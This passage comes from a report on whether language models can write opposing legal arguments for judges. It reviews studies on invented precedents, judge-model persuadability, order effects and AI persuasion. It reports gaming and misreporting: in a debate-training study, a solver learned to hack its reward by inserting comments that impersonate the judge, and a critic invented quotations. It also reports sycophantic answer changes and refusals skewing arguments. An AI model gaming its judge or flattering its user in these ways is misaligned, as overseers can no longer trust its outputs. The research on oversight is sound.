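In one set, GPT-4o-mini argued for the defendant that the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and in a public forum, but both facts came from the precedent, not the current case. With the checker, the model no longer made this argument.

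All these models are from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may refuse more reliably, though Demir's results suggest that models still sometimes answer anyway. The tests also define having no case narrowly. A real lawyer could look for a third precedent or argue from the wording of a statute, and few litigants have nothing to argue. For most disputes, a model would be more useful if it identified the weakest step in each argument than if it refused to write one.

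### How strong the arguments are

In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), Unikowsky described a test of oral argument based on *Williams v. Reed*, which he had argued before the US Supreme Court. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and the main precedents, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He found the answers clear and responsive, and several contained arguments he had not thought of, although the model misunderstood a few questions. He concluded that Claude would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. This conclusion is one lawyer's opinion based on one case, and he tidied the transcript and left out a couple of questions that no longer made sense after Claude's answers.

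Ho and Martin repeated the experiment with a newer model and *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, a case in the federal appeals court in Washington. One question was how the government would distinguish *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after Judge Sri Srinivasan pressed him. An adjudicator could therefore get a well-developed argument from a model even if counsel never reaches it. However, both hearings took place in 2024, and neither experiment rules out that the models were trained on the transcripts or later commentary.

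The invented holding that the model accepted in the TikTok experiment was a misreading of *Holder*, a leading precedent on how far courts should defer to Congress and the executive on national security. A false holding is a bigger problem in paired arguments than in a hearing, where the opposing lawyer would probably object. If a judge misremembers a precedent and puts the mistake in the prompt, the model may write two good arguments that both rely on it. Their disagreement would then hide the error, because the judge would see both sides accept it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns of the same problem when people without a lawyer describe their case using popular misconceptions about the law.

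In a study by Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026), *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions typical of a contracts course. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the answers' length and layout, so neither explains the preference. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. Newer models have since overtaken it.

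This is strong evidence that models can explain law to an expert's satisfaction. It is weaker evidence about advocacy, because a brief argues for one side instead of giving the balanced answer a student needs. The professors could also check the answers against their own knowledge of contract law, which an adjudicator in an unfamiliar area of law cannot do.

*BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task closer to advocacy, writing section headings for US Supreme Court briefs. Each heading states an argument in a sentence. GPT-4o's headings scored 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the lawyers' own, even after the researchers had removed the lawyers' weaker ones. Memorisation probably does not explain the result, because GPT-4o also scored 4.3 on briefs filed after its training ended. But another model, o3-mini, gave the scores, which may partly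 reflect a bias towards prose written by models. The researchers had first tried human experts, but the experts often disagreed with one another, and the researchers suspected some of them of using AI.

The strength of an argument also depends on choosing the right point, and fluent writing can hide a bad choice. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent won partly because it kept its secrets locked away, and the current plaintiff did not. The defendant can point to this difference, but it matters less if the current plaintiff made its employees sign confidentiality agreements, which also show an effort to protect the secrets. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) calls a difference significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down in this way.

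One study tested six models on 253 pairs of cases, using formal rules to work out the right answers. Every model listed all the differences between the cases without error. GPT-5 could tell whether a given difference could be emphasised or played down 92% of the time. But when the models had to find all the significant differences in a pair, the best was right 34% of the time, and the worst of those that used step-by-step reasoning was right only 11% of the time. The scoring was strict, since one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The newest of the models dates from August 2025. Still, a model that cannot tell a decisive difference from a trivial one may open with the trivial one, which would make its argument weaker than it could have been.

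### What the arguments leave out

In the first set of three-step tests, Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the supplied facts the models used. On the standard test, GPT-4o used 85% and GPT-4o-mini used only 42%, although GPT-4o-mini invented very little. An argument can therefore be accurate in every statement and still omit half the facts its side could have used.

Opposition seems to help models use slightly more of the facts. When Zhang and Ashley replaced one model writing all three steps at once with separate advocates who could see the earlier steps, the share of facts used rose for all four models, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. This is some of the first direct evidence on whether two language-model advocates find more than one writer does, a question that Dewatripont and Tirole's theory leaves open. The study did not compare the advocates with a neutral memo, but the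 result suggests using a separate prompt for each side and letting the later advocate read the earlier argument.

Models have more trouble when they aren't told where the gap is. Woo and colleagues deleted a heading from a brief's table of contents. When they marked the place, the best models filled it with headings that scored 4.3. When they left it unmarked, Llama 3.1 70B put a new heading in the right place in only 18 of 100 cases, and those headings scored 2.8 on average. The count of 18 is somewhat unfair to the model, which may have suggested other useful additions. The model also dates from 2024.

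Ho and Martin saw a similar weakness when they asked a model to write questions for the judges in the TikTok case. The questions were plausible enough that a conference audience was divided over which of two a human had written. But an issue that took up half of the briefs also took up about half of the questions, while judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties avoided. Paired arguments would presumably copy the parties' emphasis too. If a statute hurts both sides, neither party will dwell on it, and the advocate models probably wouldn't either.

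The moot case in Schlegel's court is the clearest example of an omission that changes the result. Schlegel was using a new research tool connected to real cases. He instructed it to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline, then write a neutral memo without a recommendation. He found the memo careful and useful, with no obvious hallucinations, but it missed that the case was moot, meaning that the court no longer had a live dispute to resolve. His law clerk thought that it was moot and told him so, and she was right. Schlegel thinks that adding an instruction to check for mootness might help the next time it is the issue, but his point is that the clerk did not need one.

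Two advocates confined to the merits could also have missed the question of mootness. A model told to defeat the request in any legitimate way would have had a reason to raise it, because a moot case ends without a decision on the merits. So the wording of the assignment may matter more than whether there are one or two arguments.

A model's search method can also cause omissions that readers can't detect from the finished text. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyse the objections in a docket of 88,800 public comments on a federal agency's repeal of its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it produced a memo with precise citations. But according to its search log, it had retrieved only the top ten results for each query, so it could have missed an objection that only one group raised.

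Better-designed searches can be very thorough. A Stanford system called STARA searched for provisions that protect federal officials from removal without cause. Justice Stephen Breyer had once published a list of such officials as a 43-page appendix. In under an hour, STARA found 93% of the officials on his list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. The task suited a machine because the target was clearly defined and the system had the whole US Code to search. An adjudicator who asks a model for every authority on a defined question is setting a similar task, but a request for the strongest case is much more open-ended.

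### When one side gets the better argument

Suppose a judge asks a model to argue for a landlord and for a tenant, and the landlord's argument is clearly better. This may be because the law favours the landlord, but it may also be because the model is better at arguing for landlords, or more likely to refuse or hedge when asked to argue for tenants.

Training data is one possible cause. Zhang and Ashley warn that a model may carry biases from its training data into its arguments. If most of the published briefs on a subject come from large companies, for example, the model will have seen more polished arguments for the companies' side. An adjudicator cannot easily correct for such a bias because, as Ho and Martin point out, developers do not disclose their choices about training.

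Refusals are another cause. In Demir's experiment, the provider's content filter for Claude Haiku 5.5 refused only one passage out of more than 5,000, and it came from a criminal case. In real courts, though, refusals would probably be concentrated in cases about violence, sexual offences or weapons. They could also affect one side more, for instance if a model describes an assault for the prosecution but weakens the defence's argument that the victim consented.

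A model may also be reluctant to argue a position that it rates as weak or objectionable. Unikowsky asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side of a case that had nothing to do with alcohol. Claude was reluctant because the amendment was irrelevant. When he told it that this was a direct order, it wrote three fluent paragraphs. The reluctance was useful information about the merits, and the order removed it. An adjudicator who presses a model until both arguments look equally confident may lose the same kind of information.

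Using a different model for each side can give one side a more persuasive advocate. Suttle and Lillis chose their advocate models because early tests suggested that some were significantly more persuasive than others, and experiments with judge models show how much such differences can affect verdicts. Having the same model argue both sides is safer, but it does not correct for the model's own leanings. Zhang and colleagues' tests do not show how large those leanings are, because their scores combine the plaintiff's and the defendant's arguments.

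Unikowsky is optimistic about equal advocacy. In his example, two lawyers who would score 7 and 4 out of 10 both score 8 with AI, so the difference in talent no longer distracts the court. But if the model is slightly biased, the scores might be 8 and 6, and the court could mistake the gap for a difference in the merits. A widely used model's bias would also recur in every court that used it, while differences between lawyers vary from case to case.

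A court could test a model for such a bias on 20 past disputes, ten won by landlords and ten by tenants. The model would argue both sides of each, and a lawyer who does not know the results would judge which argument is better. An unbiased model should write the better argument for the landlord in about ten disputes, and would do so in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The test assumes that the past decisions were fair to both sides, and it could easily miss a small bias.

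### Checks before relying on a pair

Someone has to open every authority that the arguments cite and confirm that the case exists, that the quotation is accurate, that the court said it as part of its decision, and that no later case or statute has changed the law. Software can help decide what to check first. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted the best text-writing model's answer only if a decision model agreed with it. But the most cautious decision model rejected every option in 26% of the passages that had a right answer, so such screening creates extra work. The extra work is usually worthwhile, because an unnecessary lookup does much less harm than a wrong precedent in a judgment.

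The parties' briefs are a good test of whether a model's arguments are complete. Suttle and Lillis had their advocate models write some arguments from the facts and the legal question alone, and others after reading a summary of the parties' arguments. An adjudicator could have a model write both versions. If the first version lacks a good point from a party's brief, the adjudicator learns what the model misses without the summary. Points that appear only in the model's arguments need extra care, because neither party has had a chance to answer them. If the model argues a side less well than that side's lawyer did, the adjudicator should not treat the model's version as the strongest case for that side.

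Comparing several models helps because their quality varies widely. Burgess, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Identify Arguments in Judges’ Reasons*, had four models identify the chain of argument in five recent decisions of the High Court of Australia. Average marks ranged from 20% to 90%, and even the poor answers could look well written. Those models are obsolete, so their ranking no longer matters, but poor answers from newer models can probably still look well written. If one model writes a weak argument for a tenant and another writes a strong one, the weakness comes from the first model, not from the tenant's case.

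Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are right, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. In one of Demir's passages, all six text-writing models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these".

An adjudicator can also test a prompt by adding an invented holding to a trial version to see whether either argument challenges it. Questions about whether the court should hear the case at all, such as mootness, are best put in a separate prompt before any argument on the merits. These precautions cover only problems that someone has already thought of, so they do not replace an experienced clerk who reads the file independently.

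## Experiments in which a model weighs the arguments

An adjudicator who has read two opposing arguments from a model may be tempted to ask it which side is stronger. The answer would be a recommendation, with the risks that any recommendation brings, so it matters what the answer depends on. Researchers can test this by giving a judge model the same facts and law thousands of times, changing only who argued each side or which side came first, and counting how often the result changes. Such a test is almost impossible with human judges, because each can come to a case fresh only once.

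### How much the advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote the strongest honest argument they could for each side, in at most 300 words. Each model made several attempts, which produced 1,200 arguments.

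In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, then named the party that should win. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge settings, using models that ranged from small ones anyone can download to the best commercial models of late 2025. They ran most of the models with both more and less step-by-step reasoning. Every judge received the same prompts, and there were about 24,000 trials in total.

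Chance determined which side each advocate argued, so over many trials the merits should favour none of them. If the advocate's identity made no difference, two advocates who met repeatedly would each win about half the time. Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from half:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that they won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the winner's share of the trials, here 75%.

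Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won about 63% to 91% of the time. The large commercial judge models were in the lower part of that range, at 66% to 79%. If the strongest advocate had argued for the landlord and the weakest for the tenant in 100 disputes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would otherwise have split evenly, the model would have decided about 73 of them for the landlord.

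The averages slightly exaggerate the effect. The formula counts a lead for either advocate as positive, so chance leads raise the score instead of canceling out. With about 100 trials per pair, as in this experiment, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average. Every judge model's results still differed significantly from coin tossing, but up to half the value of the lowest scores may be noise.

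### Firm judgment or random choice

A judge model can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case and keeps to it whoever argues, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge model to decide the cases without any arguments. They then gave it the facts again with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. A model with a firm view should mostly keep it, while one that follows whatever it reads should switch.

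The table compares six of the judge settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns because the older model was no longer available.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate won, average | Strongest beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Answer changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
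| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability of all, but this does not show that it was independent. A one-sided argument changed its answer 82% of the time, and it could hardly choose when it read both sides. Gemini and Claude scored almost as low for a better reason, since a one-sided argument rarely changed their answers. DeepSeek-chat seems able to tell the arguments apart, but it followed the better advocate almost everywhere.

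A model can firmly favour the party that lost in court. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 cases, but that party had won in only six of them. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the winner in six of the 12 cases where it had a significant preference, and GPT-5.1 did so in five of 11. These disagreements are not errors, because the majority in a split decision is not ground truth. But an adjudicator who asks a strong model to settle a close appeal will often get a consistent answer that a panel of judges rejected.

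Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-sided test as a conversation, in which the model saw its own earlier answer and then a reply from the user with the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it did not see its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in the conversation, 11% of the time compared with 17%. If a judge asks Claude which side is stronger and then objects with the other side's best point, Claude may change its answer only because the judge objected. Putting both arguments in a new conversation is safer, because the model then has no single user's view to agree with.

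### Reversing the order

To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in every trial in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of the trials, depending on the judge model, whereas choosing winners at random would change about half. In seven of the 20 settings, the judge model consistently favoured one position, the first in two settings and the second in five, so an adjudicator cannot correct for order by assuming that models always favour the same position.

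Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Suttle and Lillis checked this by repeating the cases without arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), so the 18% that changed after reversal is good evidence of an order effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, and ordinary variation could explain the 11% that changed after reversal. Repeating the full prompts in the original order would have been a better control.

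An adjudicator who asks a model to rank opposing arguments can easily ask twice, in separate conversations and with the arguments in opposite orders. If the two rankings differ, the adjudicator should disregard both. Carro and colleagues' small judge models would often have failed this test, because their accuracy depended heavily on which argument came first.

### What the judge models responded to

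Persuadability would be less worrying if stronger advocates won by finding better legal points, because an adjudicator benefits from hearing a good point that the other advocate missed, but not from a more polished version of the same point. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate content from form in three ways.

First, they gave the advocates a summary of the parties' actual arguments. If weaker advocates lose because they miss points, the summary should narrow the gap. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judge settings, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

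Suttle and Lillis then had GPT-4o argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the summary, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Four judge models decided each contest. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, taking 56% to 68% of the trials with GPT-4o and 51% to 59% with GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis calculate that this would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, but that figure overstates the certainty because the four judges decided the same cases and would tend to agree. Still, GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary, as it should if content matters. An adjudicator with a good set of briefs should probably let the advocate models read them.

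The third test compared American and Irish cases. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a good legal point in an American case. Persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, which fits the idea that judge models respond to legal substance. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could come from the particular cases. The tests show that content has some influence, but they don't show how much of the stronger advocates' success comes from style.

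The number of separate points in an argument also affected the outcome, but the direction depended on the judge model. In the four Qwen judge settings, the side that made more points won 55% to 59% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, that side won only 43% to 45% of the time. A party that knew which model a court used could adjust its submissions accordingly, and Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, warn that courts should expect lawyers to do this.

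Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the most persuasive advocate overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

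This weakens any inference from judge models to people. The judge models evidently responded to something the graduates did not value, so an argument that persuades a model may not persuade a judge. If two trained readers barely agree on which of two short arguments is better, a model's ranking also looks more like another opinion than a fact. However, the graduates were not experienced judges, and several of the arguments may have been about equally good.

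### Unstable answers and settled law

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested consistency more directly in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each giving the facts, the two parties and the competing arguments, and repeatedly asked models which party should win. Even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the wording, at zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer when asked the identical question again. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that some of the models did so on up to half of the questions.

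Those models are old, and newer ones seem more consistent. In Suttle and Lillis's trials without arguments, the large commercial models gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. An adjudicator who asks a model only once still cannot tell whether its answer is the usual one.

Models look much more reliable when the law supplies an answer. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and the court must choose between the law of Kansas, which caps her damages for pain and similar harms at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which would give her the full $750,000. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the law of the state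 with the most significant relationship to the case, usually the parties' home state. The experimenters also varied how sympathetic each party was.

The judges reached the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Neither the judges nor the models significantly favoured the sympathetic party. Among older models, GPT-4o reached the expected answer 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 did so poorly because it chose the law of the home state every time, even when the Wyoming rule forbade it. Running GPT-5 200 times is like asking one judge 200 times, so the results show how consistent GPT-5 is but not how a group of different AI judges would behave.

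The judges' departures from the expected answers may not all be mistakes. Applying the cap was the expected answer in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Posner and Saran suspect that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. They also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, because it lists several factors and leaves room for judgment.

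Every judge had 50 minutes to decide, with a memorandum from each party and the full text of the authorities cited. Even with opposing memoranda written by people, the judges disagreed on a routine question. Because no group worked without the memoranda, the experiment cannot show whether they helped.

*Judge AI*, by the same authors, compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on an appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o followed the precedent it received, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. The judges gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. The 40% figure is rough because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case. The precedent was also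 persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to depart from it.

When a model calls one side stronger, the main reason may therefore be that this side is closer to the stated rule. That can be a useful check on an adjudicator who sympathizes with one side. It is less useful when the law properly leaves room for fairness or consequences, because the model may give too little weight to the side that relies on them. The same generation of models that followed a clear rule perfectly changed their answers depending on the advocate in split appeals, so models appear to be most dependable on the questions where an adjudicator least needs to read two arguments.

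A model's answers also depend on the materials it receives. Engel and colleagues had seven models predict the outcome of 13 cases on freedom of assembly at the European Court of Human Rights. Giving the models relevant passages from the Court's own guide, or a structured map of its doctrine, brought their outcomes and reasons substantially closer to the Court's. An adjudicator who wants a ranking would probably do better to give the model the governing test than to rely on its training.

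### When criticism helps a weak judge

Several studies from 2026 used a weaker model as the judge to study how people or older models might supervise more capable ones. The judge's verdict serves as a reward label, which marks a model's answer as good or bad during training. If the judge accepts wrong answers as right, the model learns to produce convincing mistakes.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered programming or logic problems, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer. The judge could see the whole problem, so it did not depend on the debaters for the facts, unlike judges in experiments where the story was hidden. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own answer without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it assessed as false, which makes this a fairer comparison than most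 earlier versions of consultancy.

Debate improved the judge's marking by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, and had no effect in the other two. It helped when two conditions were both met: the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the failed pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% of them, and summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it. The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because they are based on five pairings.

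Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later replies changed few verdicts and did not affect the judge's overall score in the successful pairings. The critic's first statement was already a reply to a complete answer, which may explain why further replies added little here, despite the earlier finding that replies helped a judge model on hard reading questions. This is another reason for adjudicators to let the second advocate model read the first argument. The critic could also agree with the answer, unlike an advocate with an assigned side, so the study supports an independent critique of a draft at least as much as paired arguments.

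### Advocates trained to win

Ordinary models argue because they are prompted to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training rewards them for winning. They trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Such training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting the judge's errors.

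Without a critic, the judge's marks kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution used this trick or a similar one. The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as at the start for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

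The result depended on word limits. In early runs without them, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that a parallel study by Wells and colleagues also found that critics learned to win with spurious objections.

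Word limits did not stop the critic from being dishonest. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. Letting the solver reply helped the weak judge return to the mathematics, although the rebuttals were also full of bold type and accusations. In some runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it behaved the same as a critic instructed to attack. An adjudicator's request for an honest argument may therefore not override the behavior that training has rewarded.

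The danger is smaller for a court that uses a general-purpose model today, because the model was not trained against the particular judge using it. The danger would grow if a company tuned a model for legal advocacy on which arguments judges accept or rate highly.

Equal word limits are an easy precaution for paired arguments, but there is also a case for letting each side present everything it has. One compromise is for each side to submit a short argument and attach a complete list of the supporting authorities and passages of the record. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where an objection is either right or wrong, and they expect judges to find plausible but unsound arguments harder to detect in less clear-cut fields.

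### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

In disagreement resolution, models work together to find the source of their disagreement instead of competing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models answered difficult exam questions, and the researchers kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. The models then spent up to five turns looking for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge model read the exchange and chose an answer. The researchers compared this method with debate, in which neither model could change its answer, and with two arguments written independently.

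| What the judge model read | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

The two independent arguments most closely resemble paired arguments, and they worked better than debate with both pairs of experts. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. The large gain over judging without help is misleading, because the experts had already narrowed several options to two, one of which was always correct.

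Disagreement resolution did best overall, but a judge would have done better by always taking the first answer of the more accurate expert in each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2, which would have been right 64.6% of the time. The judge also had little to decide, because the two experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. One judge model, when checked, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right. On the hardest exam, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on a wrong answer, and judge models were then right about 38% of the time, compared with 57% when they read the independent arguments.

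The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate also depended on the strength of the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge models but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict, while a consensus is easier for weaker ones to accept.

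An experienced adjudicator is presumably more like the stronger judges than the weakest ones, at least on questions of law. Consensus would also leave the decision to the models and hide the disagreement that the adjudicator wanted to see. Looking for the crux is still worthwhile without consensus. After reading two arguments about a lease, a judge could ask the model to identify the exact point on which the arguments differ, such as whether a repair clause covers the roof, and then read the clause.

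### From judge models to human adjudicators

Judge models are useful for finding faults in a procedure, because a researcher can repeat a trial until a small effect becomes visible, but they are poor guides to how large the effect will be in people. Sitting judges can also show order effects, but the size and direction of these effects differed from one judge model to another. Nobody has given human judges the same split cases with arguments from stronger and weaker advocates, so the models' persuadability scores can't be compared with a human score. Suttle and Lillis regard senior lawyers and judges as the right people to compare the models with.

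People may not share some of the models' faults. Claude gave way when it saw its earlier answer and an objection, whereas people often defend a position they have already taken. The federal judges also weighed precedent differently from the models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not most judge models, so neither success nor failure with models proves how paired arguments would work with people.

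Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are the most likely to carry over to human adjudicators, because they depend less on the quirks of language models. An argument can improve a decision only if it contains something the adjudicator did not know or had not noticed, and only if the adjudicator tests it before relying on it. In court, the two conditions are hard to meet together. A specialist judge can easily check an argument in their own field but may learn little from it, while a judge new to the field has far more to learn but is much less able to tell whether the argument is sound.

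## Experiments on persuasion, framing and policy questions

An adjudicator who reads both sides can still be misled if one argument makes far more claims than the other, if both accept a loaded question, or if a hopeless case looks respectable. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments on political persuasion and on how models react to wording. Very few of those experiments gave anyone a pair of arguments, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

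### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the persuasion experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

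The most effective of eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The researchers also checked about 467,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven inaccurate claims. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

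Persuasion did not seem to depend on lying. When the researchers told one model to make up its facts, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors seem to come instead from the model making more claims than it can support. Asking each advocate model for everything that helps its side is otherwise a good way to stop selective arguments from obscuring the weight of the evidence, but these errors are a drawback. Requiring a source for every claim would at least make the false ones easier to find.

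A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. An adjudicator who reads two briefs and then questions the model about only one of them may therefore be swayed further toward that side.

### Models against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, although the results depended heavily on the model, the format and the subject. Several large experiments have found models more persuasive than people.

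*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had to promote, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the promoted answer was right, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader and 85% of the time with a person. When it was wrong, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a person.

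Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for a wrong answer. If right and wrong assignments are equally common, these figures imply that quiz takers would be right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a person. Claude was more persuasive but left quiz takers less accurate, which matches Khan and colleagues' finding about lone advocates.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against much tougher human opponents. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, picked the policy issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write as slowly and as briefly as people. Unrestricted models wrote nearly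 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while restricted models wrote 55 words per reply and made about 12 claims.

People could hardly tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An adjudicator who knows the field might do better, but it would be unwise to rely on noticing errors while reading.

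The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A judge who decides soon after reading a model's argument would feel most of its effect, but nobody has tested whether waiting leads to better decisions.

### From one side to two

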